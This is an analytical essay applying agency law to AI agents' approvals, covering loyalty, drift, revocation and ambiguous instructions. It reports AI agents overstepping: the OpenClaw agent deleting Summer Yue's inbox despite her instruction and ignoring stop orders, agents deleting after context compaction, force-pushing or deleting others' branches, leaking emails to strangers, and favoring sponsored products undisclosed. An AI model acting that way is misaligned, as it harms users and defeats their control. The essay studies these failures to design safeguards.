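In a hypothetical example of the rule, the owner of a menagerie (a collection of animals kept for show) gives an agent $100,000 to spend on animals "as you see fit", and the agent buys cobras.

Suppose the agent knows that the owner refuses to show snakes. The words permit the purchase, but the agent has no authority to make it, because the agent knows that the owner did not mean to include snakes. This is true even if the cobras were a bargain, visitors would have paid to see them, and the owner's reason for disliking snakes is a poor one.

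Now suppose the agent does not know this and has no reason to suspect it. Menageries commonly keep snakes, and the owner's words were very broad. A reasonable person in the agent's position would think the owner was content to leave the choice to the agent, so the agent has authority and the owner must accept the cobras. Desai and Riedl likewise conclude from the *Restatement* that a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it later but must accept the agent's reasonable choices.

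Of the four readings, only the agency-law one separates these cases, because it alone makes the result depend on the agent's knowledge, which is all that changed. The three simpler readings cover the purchase both times. It falls within the literal words "as you see fit", cobras serve the purpose of stocking a menagerie, and an owner who lets someone else choose the animals could foresee that the choice might include a snake.

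The result also distributes the risk sensibly. An agent who knows about the objection can avoid the loss by buying something else. If the agent doesn't know, the owner could have prevented the loss by adding "no snakes", which takes much less effort than anticipating every animal an agent might choose.

An agent who did not know but should have falls between these cases. Suppose the menagerie's brochure promises visitors that they won't meet any snakes. An agent about to spend $100,000 on animals would normally look at the menagerie's exhibits and advertising. If this agent didn't, its ignorance doesn't give it authority to buy snakes. Similarly, a coding agent that never opened the Makefile may lack authority to run `make clean`.

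An agent that doesn't know the owner dislikes snakes can still be disloyal. If it chooses cobras because the dealer pays it a secret commission, it breaches its duty unless the owner consented, even though the animals and the price are the same as before. Under section 8.06, consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, disclosed all the material facts it knew or should have known, and dealt fairly. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. "As you see fit" does not meet these conditions, because the owner said it without knowing about the commission.

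Under Section 8.06, if a shopping agent's provider earns a commission from a seller, a user who approves "Buy from this seller, $350" has not consented to the conflict of interest unless the prompt mentions the commission. Approving "always allow purchases" also doesn't cover a conflict the user had no reason to expect.

### What an AI agent knows

The cobra example depends on what the agent knew, which is hard to establish for software. Kolt notes that what knowledge a model retains, and whether it reports that knowledge accurately, are still open scientific questions.

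Suppose a user tells her AI assistant in March that she will never again fly with a certain airline. In June she approves "Book any flight to Rome under $400", and the assistant books that airline. Her remark is in a saved memory file that the software did not load for this task. A human assistant who had forgotten the remark would probably be at fault. It is less clear whether a remark in an unloaded file counts as the software's knowledge.

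Asking the agent may not help. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite research showing that a model's explanation of a decision need not match how it reached that decision. They also describe an incident, which Shapira and colleagues reported in 2026, in which an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session.

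One workable approach is to define an agent's knowledge by its records. The agent knows whatever was in the text the software gave it when it acted, and it should know whatever a reasonable search of its saved memory and the project would have found. An auditor can check both. This ignores what the agent sincerely believed, but most of the legal test is objective anyway. The "should know" part is essential because without it, a company could widen its agent's authority by designing it to forget relevant information.

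### Whose agent it is

Agency law also assumes that the agent can tell whose wishes count. Cheong and colleagues object that a human agent normally works for an identifiable principal, while several parties shape an AI agent at once. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer writes its standing instructions, and the user types a request. Training and standing instructions determine how an AI agent reasons, so these companies also influence it far more deeply than an outsider could influence a human agent. A seller can bribe a broker, for example, but can't rebuild the broker's reasoning.

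The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favor stores that share their revenue. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls such hidden influences "shadow principals". Lee argues that they undermine the goals of agency law and that current law has no adequate tools to deal with them. But she would adapt the law's existing tools to AI agents rather than abandon them.

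Cheong and colleagues cite evidence of this problem from tests of 23 language models by Wu and others (2026), a different team from the one that built Caper. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and did not tell users about the sponsorship.

Desai and Riedl show how little the wording of an instruction helps in determining what a user has authorized. A user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and the agent buys one with all the right features for $350, though an identical model was on sale elsewhere for $300. In one version, the agent preferred the first seller because of its stand against animal cruelty, which matched values from the agent's training. In another, the agent's provider had a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the limit and achieves the stated purpose, and a user who set a limit of $450 could foresee paying $350.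 A loyal agent would still have bought the cheaper phonograph, or at least told her about it.

Desai and Riedl trace part of the problem to the order in which models prioritize instructions. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a developer's instructions took priority over the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a store's agent steers a customer who asks about a competitor's product back to the store's own. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an agent would, in legal terms, be working for the store. This isn't necessarily improper, since customers know that shop assistants work for the shop, but it becomes a problem when the user thinks the agent works for her. The product has to make clear whether it is working for her before anyone can say what a loyal agent would have taken her approval to mean.

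Strangers can also get an agent to work for them. In incidents reported by Shapira and colleagues, agents disclosed 124 emails containing private data after a non-owner called a request urgent, and a false display name was enough to gain administrator access. Desai and Riedl reply that malicious users started these failures, often with considerable effort and not always successfully. Even so, an agent that interprets instructions perfectly can still act for the wrong person if it mistakes a stranger for its principal.

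Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted would be a kind of henchman. Agency law limits obedience too, since the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. An agent that refuses to help with fraud therefore withholds nothing that a human agent would have owed the user. Hidden sales preferences come from the provider, like safety rules, but they use gaps in the user's instructions to make money at her expense, which the duty of loyalty is meant to prevent.

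### The objection that software owes no duties

An AI system is not a legal agent. Under section 1.01, agency arises only when one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Kolt notes that "person" means an individual, an organization, a government body, or another entity with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations. Software currently has no such capacity. Desai and Riedl add that it can't consent to a relationship with anyone. They credit DeMott with distinguishing a tool, which increases what a person can do, from a legal agent, which extends the principal's legal personality.

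In 2006, DeMott compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt thinks such comparisons no longer describe the technology, because current systems can deceive people and strategically withhold information. Duke University's page on DeMott lists a 2026 article by her, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*.

The main objection to the agency-law reading builds on this legal point. Human agents are not naturally loyal, so the law relies on their self-interest to keep them loyal. A disloyal broker can lose money, reputation and future work. Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter it. Suing the companies behind it is also difficult, because many of them shaped its behavior and few left evidence of what they contributed. On this view, if an approval means whatever a loyal agent would take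 it to mean, software gets a human agent's discretion without the restraints that make it tolerable.

They also question whether "a reasonable person in the agent's position" means anything for software. Courts have an idea of what a competent broker does from licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurance. AI agents have benchmarks, but developers designed these to compare models, and a court can't tell from a high score how a careful agent would have understood an approval.

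Some of the evidence Cheong and colleagues present concerns reliability. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and 14 leading agents became more accurate over 18 months, but their consistency did not improve as much. Better models may correct such failures, but greater capability would not by itself give an agent assets to lose or give courts an agreed standard of careful conduct.

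The usual reply is that the standard has two uses. Courts use it to decide what an agent had authority to do, and the threat of liability gives agents a reason to stay within that authority. Only the second use depends on punishing the agent. Someone reviewing the phonograph purchase can therefore ask what a loyal agent would have done with that instruction, even though the software that made the purchase owed nobody anything. The loyal agent can be hypothetical, like the "reasonable person" against whom lawyers already judge people.

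Using the standard this way also does not require making software a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that the law can give artificial agency legal consequences without granting AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral standing. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan goes further and calls personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has treated nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may act without any identifiable human in that role. Rajagopalan therefore sees the problem as one of enforcement, which a change of legal status would not solve.

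Giving software legal status could even make enforcement harder. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount. The airline later argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, but Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try the argument if the law starts treating software as an agent in its own right. They therefore use agency law only by analogy, as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to computer science for ways to meet that specification.

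Kolt is more willing to reason from the legal duties, and suggests subjecting an AI agent's discretion to an overarching duty of loyalty. But he thinks the usual ways of controlling agents, through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on software. Desai and Riedl object that his proposals are too general for engineers to build from and that he neglects third parties. The two sides disagree mostly about remedies, since neither thinks the law of human agents can be applied to programs unchanged.

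The reply does not fully answer another point from Cheong and colleagues. For a human agent, loyalty is a standard for judging decisions after the agent has made them, but for software, they argue, it becomes a "design specification" that somebody has to anticipate and encode in advance. If so, loyalty loses much of the advantage the *Restatement* claims for it, which is that nobody has to think of everything beforehand.

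A defender can answer that the work moves from the user to the provider. A company can train a model once to interpret instructions loyally, using a general tendency instead of a list of every case, and millions of users can then give it short instructions. But Kolt observes that translating loyalty into software is, on some level, the problem of AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, which nobody has fully solved. The provider doing this training is also one of the parties whose interests may conflict with the user's.

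### Designing and training for loyalty

The cobra example could serve as a test for AI agents. A tester would give an agent the same instruction and the same shops twice, but include a note about the owner's dislike of snakes in only one run. The agent passes if it avoids snakes when it has the note and treats them as an allowed purchase when it doesn't. The run without the note is needed because an agent that avoided every unusual purchase, or asked about each one, would pass the other run without having interpreted anything. Desai and Riedl suggest that a company might receive some legal protection if it could show through rigorous tests that it followed best practice. They think the requirement to avoid conflicts of interest may be clear enough for companies to design for it and prove they have met it.

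They would also make loyalty an aim of training. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The agent that bought the $350 phonograph was helpful in that it found the right product within the budget, but it did not put the user's interests first. Kolt discusses a stricter safeguard, which is to presume that the agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its action serves the user.

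Desai and Riedl also propose changing the approval prompt so that the agent explains its understanding of the task before it does anything irreversible. For the urgent document, the prompt might read: "Send by FedEx for $150. You said it was urgent and gave no price limit." A user who sees this can add a limit before the agent spends the money. On the agency-law reading, the agent's interpretation of her instructions is the most important thing for the prompt to show.

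Desai and Riedl caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it made a decision, and that a poor explanation can create unwarranted trust in the system. This is a smaller problem for approvals than for later investigations, because the user can check whether she said it was urgent and whether she minds paying $150 without knowing how the model reached its decision.

A designer also has to decide whether the agent may use its beliefs about the user's wishes to widen an approval as well as narrow it. If the agent holds back an approved command because it mistakenly thinks the user would not want the result, she has to answer one more question. If it goes beyond what she approved because it misjudges her wishes, she may lose money or data, and the error may have come from a stranger's email. A cautious designer could therefore let the agent narrow any approval on this basis, but widen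 one only within limits that other software enforces, such as a spending cap. With a cap of $100, the agent would have to interrupt the manager's phone call to ask before sending the document by FedEx.

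## When circumstances change after the approval

An agent often acts within seconds of an approval, but a queued message may wait overnight, and a standing approval may last for years. Over that time, what the agent does can come to differ from what the person approved. This is called drift, and it can arise in three ways.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. a user approves an email sending a project summary to Alice, her contact at a partner firm, and the software holds the email until 5 p.m.

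- The call may change. By five o'clock, the agent has replaced the summary with a longer one.
- The facts may change. The email is the same to the letter, but at noon Alice left to join a competitor.
- A standing approval may reach a situation nobody had in mind. In this version the user never saw the email. Last spring she pressed "always allow" for emails to Alice, and the two firms are now suing each other.

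A person approves a call *c* in state *s*<sub>0</sub>, and the agent runs a call *c′* in state *s*<sub>1</sub>. If the call has changed, *c′* ≠ *c*. If only the facts have changed, *c′* = *c*, but *s*<sub>1</sub> differs from *s*<sub>0</sub> in a way that matters. With a standing approval, the person approved a set of calls without reading them, and *c′* belongs to that set.

| Reading | The summary grows longer | Alice changes jobs | "Always allow" meets a lawsuit |
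|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Purpose | Covered, if the additions help to inform the partner | Not covered | Not covered, if the purpose was to work together |
| Effects | Covered, if the user could foresee what it would reveal | Not covered, unless she had reason to expect the move | Not covered, unless she could foresee the dispute |
| Agency-law | Covered, if a loyal agent would think she wanted it | Not covered once the agent knows, or should know | Not covered once the agent knows, or should know |

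Software can enforce the literal reading against a changed call by comparing digests, but that comparison can't detect Alice's new job or the lawsuit.

The purpose and agency-law readings differ if the agent has no way of knowing that Alice has moved to a competitor. On the purpose reading, the approval doesn't cover sending her the summary, whatever the agent knew, because doing so doesn't keep the partner informed. The approval does cover it on the agency-law reading. An agent can follow the agency-law rule because the rule never depends on facts the agent can't learn, but the user's summary still ends up with a competitor.

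Standing approvals are the hardest case for the effects reading. *F* is fixed when the user presses the button, and she can foresee very little then about an email the agent will write next year. If we apply this reading strictly, her "always" would cover only situations much like last spring's.

Whether the call or the facts have changed can depend on how the software describes the call. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after a browser agent picks a target but before it clicks. Suppose a person approves a click on "Cancel", and a "Buy" button then takes its place. If the software described the approved call as a click at that point on the screen, the call is the same and the facts have changed. If it described the call as a click on the button marked "Cancel", clicking "Buy" is a different call.

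A designer can therefore make the software treat some changes in circumstances as changes to the approved call. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, ties an approval to the exact command and folder, according to its documentation, *exec approvals*. For a script, it also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and if that file changes before the run, OpenClaw refuses to run it "instead of executing drifted content". The documentation describes this as a best effort. It covers one file, so a change in a second file that the script loads could go unnoticed. Changes to a tool on someone else's server are even harder to detect. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same.

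### Authority that ends without a message

In the law of agency, under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent's actual authority ends on the terms the two sides agreed, or when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". The principal does not have to say anything. If the agent reads Alice's farewell note at noon, it loses its authority to send the summary, even though the approval is still in the queue. It also loses its authority if it receives the note and ignores it, because the test is what it should have concluded.

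Under section 3.07, the death of an individual principal ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. An agent with a standing approval to pay a user's heating bill would therefore keep that authority after the user died, until it had notice of the death.

Changed facts can also seem to give an agent more authority. DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement*, uses two such cases. In one, a principal tells an agent to buy no more horses, and then a horse dies. If the principal gave the order because the stable was full, that reason is gone, and the agent may think a replacement would be welcome. In the other, a patrol comes across an unguarded enemy general. If the patrol was ordered only to observe, the officer who gave the order was surely not thinking of such a chance, and might be furious at the patrol for letting it pass.

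Section 3.09 only ends authority, so it doesn't help an agent that wants to do more. The agent would have to rely on section 2.01, which requires its belief about the principal's wishes to match what the principal has said or done, and the owner's last instruction was not to buy horses. The agent is also guessing at the reason for that instruction, when it could phone the owner and ask whether to buy. If the owner was actually short of money or planning to give up the business, a death in the stable would be no reason to buy.

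The general is a harder case because he may be gone before anyone can ask. But the patrol may know very little about the wider situation. Its own side may be following the general to a hidden headquarters or negotiating with him, or he may have been left unguarded as a trap.

When circumstances change, an AI agent can usually ask the user before acting. Suppose a user tells an agent to rent no more servers, and one of the existing servers fails overnight. The agent can send a message and wait for a reply. If waiting would be ruinous, the user can authorize an emergency replacement in advance, up to a stated price. Agents also need to be cautious because a change in circumstances is easy to fake. A stranger can email the agent about an emergency that never happened.

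### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. According to her account, reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Yue wrote that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

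A screenshot of Yue's messages shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail, including one it labelled the "Nuclear option". She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she killed the processes there.

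Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted her entire inbox. Yue called relying on her test a "rookie mistake". The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so it could not have revealed the problem.

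Yue had not approved any deletions, so none of the four readings covers them. She had asked for suggestions and said the agent must get her approval before acting. Losing that instruction didn't give the agent authority to act, since it should have known what she had said.

According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it replied that it did and had violated the instruction. The reply suggests that the instruction had survived, contrary to her explanation, but this evidence is weak because Yue restated the instruction in her question and a model's account of its own past decisions may be wrong.

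### When software has notice of a "stop"

Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A human agent usually has notice once a letter arrives or someone answers the phone, but it is less clear what counts as notice to OpenClaw.

The software aborts a task at once only if it recognizes a message as a stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a code change, shows that the documentation previously listed `/stop` and six single words, such as "stop" and "abort". None of Yue's three orders was on that list. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and accepted punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands,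 aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of her phrases. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the timing and wording suggest the earlier software had treated her orders as ordinary conversation.

Ordinary messages can reach the model late. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which describes a later version, says that by default the software delivers a new message after the current tool calls finish and before the model's next turn. If the task can't accept messages while it runs, the software holds them until the task ends. Users can instead choose a setting that makes every new message abort the task. The default in February may have been different, so it is unclear whether the model read Yue's orders and ignored them or received them too late.

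Suppose a user approves a mass deletion and then sends a message calling it off. If the agent has notice only when the model receives her message, deletions that run while the message sits in a queue are still authorized. It seems better to count from the moment the software receives it. The notice rule protects a human agent who acts in good faith before learning of the change and might otherwise have to pay for the mistake, but a program doesn't need that protection. The company behind the program also decides how long messages wait, so if notice began only when the model received them, a slower queue would prolong the agent's authority.

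Any person would understand "Stop don't do anything" as an order to stop, so a user who sends it has revoked the agent's authority even if the phrase isn't on a fixed list of stop commands. Such a list is still useful because it works even when the model misinterprets the message. A more cautious design would pause the task at any message that might be an order to stop and then check with the user, though it would also pause at "don't stop now".

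Even prompt notice can't undo everything an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has gone. Withdrawing access to a data source blocks future reads, but the agent may already hold copies. Once it has submitted a request to an outside service, cancelling its credentials does not cancel the request, and nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority also doesn't by itself end apparent authority, so a supplier who reasonably believes that a purchasing agent is still authorized can hold the user to an order placed after the revocation.

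### Summaries that keep the task and lose the limits

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told to, let its history grow to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and compacted it. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. None of the 100 sessions had deleted email before compaction, but 30 did afterwards.

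The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had dropped the instruction, and in two of the 25 in which the instruction survived. When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction, using the same summaries, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction explains most of the deletions, but some agents disobeyed an instruction they had just received.

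Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was in full view, but after one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of cases. In a smaller test, violations did not rise for rules in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, because the software did not summarize that message. They rose by 50 percentage points for rules that the user had typed in the conversation, as Yue had.

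Compaction is selective because it is meant to let the work continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied leading models from earlier that year on long programming and research tasks. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and about two were missing by the tenth. In records of real work with coding agents, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it was building, but a limit stated in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

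Compaction can keep the instruction to tidy the inbox but drop the requirement to ask first, which in effect pushes the agent towards a crude purpose reading. The user may not notice, because the work goes on as before. Salle and colleagues found that for the two models that could read the most text at once, compacting earlier and more often made little difference to task scores.

### Expiry and single use

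The simplest remedy is to let approvals expire. Section 3.09 allows this, since authority can end on terms the two sides agreed to. If the approval for Alice's email had lasted an hour, her move at noon would not have mattered. OpenClaw also sets a time limit on requests for approval. According to its *exec-approvals.md*, a request that nobody answers in time counts as a refusal, so a late "yes" can't release a command that may no longer make sense.

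Letting approvals expire fits the effects reading best, because people foresee the next hour better than the next year. It also helps with standing approvals, because the user has to decide again in the new circumstances. But elapsed time is a poor guide to whether circumstances have changed. Alice could change jobs a minute after the approval, while permission to pay the same rent might stay sound for a decade. Short limits also mean more prompts, and approvals may lapse while a task waits three weeks for a colleague's reply.

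Making an approval valid for only one use fits the literal reading, but Zhou and Zhang show that the limit has to apply to the whole task, not to each agent. Suppose a user lets an agent buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the software has to check what remains of the task's limit and reserve it in a single step, before either agent orders.

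If the connection fails during the purchase, the software has to keep the item reserved until the shop confirms what happened. Shops can recognize a repeated order if both attempts carry the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang note that after a failure an agent may change the order, split it or switch to another tool, and software may then have no way to match the new attempt to the old one.

### A fresh check before the action

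Rechecking the facts just before acting deals with changes more directly. Let *K* be the conditions the approval depended on, such as the partner's directory still listing Alice. The software runs the call only if *K* holds in *s*<sub>1</sub>. This check mainly suits the purpose and agency-law readings, because it tests whether the action still makes sense. It can also spare the user some prompts. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold, instead of asking again at every step.

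However, few people would think to include "we are not suing each other" in *K*. A strict condition can also block an action over a harmless change, as when the software doesn't make a payment because the price fell by five euros.

The facts may change between the check and the action. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested three remedies in AI agents: rewriting the user's request, monitoring the facts for changes, and joining two tool calls into one so that less can happen between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the three remedies together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks.

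### Keeping the conditions outside the agent's memory

None of these checks would have helped Yue if the software had stored her condition only in the conversation. One remedy is to keep a separate copy of the user's limits and add it back after each compaction. Chen did this with the rules in the experiment, and violations fell from 30% to zero. It added about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. It also worked against text planted to make the summary omit the rule.

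Somebody must identify the rules before Chen's method can be used. Wang and colleagues had a small language model do this by reading each of the user's messages and adding any limits to a register. The register kept more than 90% of the limits in all three of their settings, whereas ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. Processing a history of 100,000 tokens took between 0.03 and 13 seconds, depending mostly on how many messages the user had written. But because the register only grows, it may keep a limit that the user has since lifted.

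A register suits the agency-law reading, which needs a reliable record of what the principal said. But the model may not follow the register, as the 13 sessions that ended in deletions after a fresh reminder show. For actions that are hard to undo, a stronger safeguard is separate software that blocks the delete command until an approval is on record. This suits the literal reading, and it would have protected Yue's inbox regardless of what the summary left out.

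The block requires someone to turn "don't action until I tell you to" into a rule that stops deletions but still lets the agent read and sort the mail. The software also needs a way to detect the approval. If Yue had looked through the suggestions and replied "looks good", the software would have had to classify her reply as an instruction to delete the emails or only as praise for the list.

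## When an approval can be read in more than one way

Many approvals are as unclear as "looks good". For example, "Yes, tidy that up" leaves open how much the agent may throw away. If the agent acts on one reasonable meaning and the person meant another, someone has to bear any resulting loss. The agent could often have prevented that loss by asking one more question, so it also matters when it should have asked.

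### An order for 500 tons of sugar

In the 1860s an English merchant named Livingston ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, at or below a set price. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if that helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons at his price, which they shipped. Livingston refused it, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The agents had understood that he would take less if they could not get the full amount at his price.

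In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, ruled for the agents. *Secretarial practice*, an old handbook, quotes the rule that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent honestly acts on one, "it is not competent for the principal to repudiate the act as unauthorized". The principal bears the risk that the agent misunderstands the order because he chose the words and could have made them clearer.

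The rule protects an agent only if it honestly chooses between meanings the words can have. It doesn't protect an agent that knows what the principal meant or one that looks for a loophole. The handbook also expects the agent to apply its interpretation consistently. An AI agent that took "old" to mean a month on Monday and a week on Tuesday would have trouble showing that it followed the same instruction on both days.

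A New York court applied the same rule in 1893, in *Kinnear v. Powell*, to unclear wording in the principal's own letters of instruction. In an approval prompt, the agent usually writes the words and the user only presses a key. If the agent writes "Clean up old branches?" and the user says yes, the reason for the rule no longer applies, because it was the agent who could have been clearer. It makes more sense for the agent's side to bear the risk of an unclear prompt, while the user bears the risk of an unclear request.

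Sometimes the unclear words concern the approval itself. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered a document appointing agents, which had a clause about the principals' approval of contracts. Applying *Ireland v Livingston*, the court held that the clause could reasonably mean that a contract bound the principals provisionally, unless they gave notice that they would not perform it. An agent told to "run purchases past me" could likewise wait for a "yes", or announce each purchase and go ahead unless the user objects. Waiting is safer, because the user might be asleep and unable to object.

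### When the agent can easily check

A letter from Mauritius to England took weeks, so the sugar agents could not easily ask Livingston what he meant. Over a century later, the Court of Appeal considered ambiguous instructions in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a bank's promise to pay a seller. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that anyone who relies on an ambiguity must have acted reasonably. He added that if the ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, it may well be right for an agent to ask before acting, especially with modern communications.

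This limit matters much more for AI agents than it did for merchants. A coding agent can usually ask its user what they meant, so it will seldom be reasonable for it to notice two meanings and pick one. The older rule still helps when the agent has no reason to notice a second meaning. Suppose a user asks it to delete "the March backup" and it finds only one. If the user meant another backup, on a drive the agent can't see, the mistake comes from the instruction.

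The agent can't pay for a mistake, so in practice the dispute is between the user and the company that provides the agent. The company can reasonably point to the user's unclear wording if the ambiguity was hidden, but that defence is weak if the agent saw two meanings and guessed when it could have asked.

Asking isn't always possible or welcome, though. DeMott's patrol may lose the enemy general while it waits for an answer. DeMott also says that some principals leave their instructions vague on purpose. Those principals have already decided that the agent should choose, and asking them returns the choice to them.

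When a user starts a long job at midnight and goes to bed, the agent can't ask what an ambiguous approval meant. It can often do the part that isn't in doubt and leave the question for the morning. It is harder for the agent to tell whether a user was vague on purpose. "Pick whatever colours you like" plainly leaves the choice to the agent, but a user who says "Clean up the old branches" may not realize that there is a choice to make.

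### "Clean up the old branches"

A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep branches on their own computers and on a server they share with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

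Suppose six branches on that computer have been untouched for three months, and the main project already contains the work from four of them. The server holds twelve more branches that have been untouched for as long, and colleagues created five of those.

On the literal reading, the user hasn't approved any tool call, because the request doesn't name one. The agent has to propose an exact command, including the name of every branch, and wait for an answer.

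Reading the approval by its purpose allows the agent to do more. The user presumably wants a shorter list of branches, and deleting the four finished ones partly achieves that without losing any work. Deleting the other two would also shorten the list but destroy unfinished work that the user had not agreed to risk, so the agent should ask about those. The request doesn't make clear whether the user also wants branches deleted from the server.

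On the effects reading, the user could foresee losing his own old branches but probably not the five that belong to colleagues, since he may not know they exist. The agent can fix this by showing him a list of the branches it would delete, with their owners' names.

The agency-law reading depends on what else the agent knows. If the user complained about clutter on the server that morning, a loyal agent would think he meant the server. If he has never deleted anything there, the agent would start with his own computer. Either way, it would ask before deleting his colleagues' branches, because he is unlikely to want a quarrel with them and can answer in seconds.

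Without further signs of what the user wanted, all four readings require the agent in Anthropic's incident to ask before deleting anything on the server. They differ mainly on the four finished branches, where only the literal reading requires it to ask. In this case, the choice of reading affects how often the agent interrupts the user more than whether it prevents the worst outcome.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

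Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, has to interpret requests like this thousands of times a day. According to Anthropic, an action passes through up to four steps.

1. Actions that only read or search run without review. So do actions that match the user's narrow standing approvals. Auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's history.
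3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that acts as the automated approver. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again, reasons at more length and decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

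The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic's rule on authorization is that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". So "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is meant to block that too, because the job might belong to someone else.

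In *Ireland v Livingston*, the sugar agents could act on either reasonable meaning of their instructions, but under auto mode an unclear request authorizes neither meaning until the user chooses. The stricter rule suits an agent that can ask the user in seconds. It resembles the literal reading, except that the user only has to specify the target and the kind of action, not approve the exact call.

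The classifier doesn't always apply the rule correctly. Anthropic tested it on 52 "overeager" actions from real sessions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

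In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes waiting for review). The agent then force-pushed, overwriting the version on the server, and the classifier treated the user's words as permission. In other cases, it treated the approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

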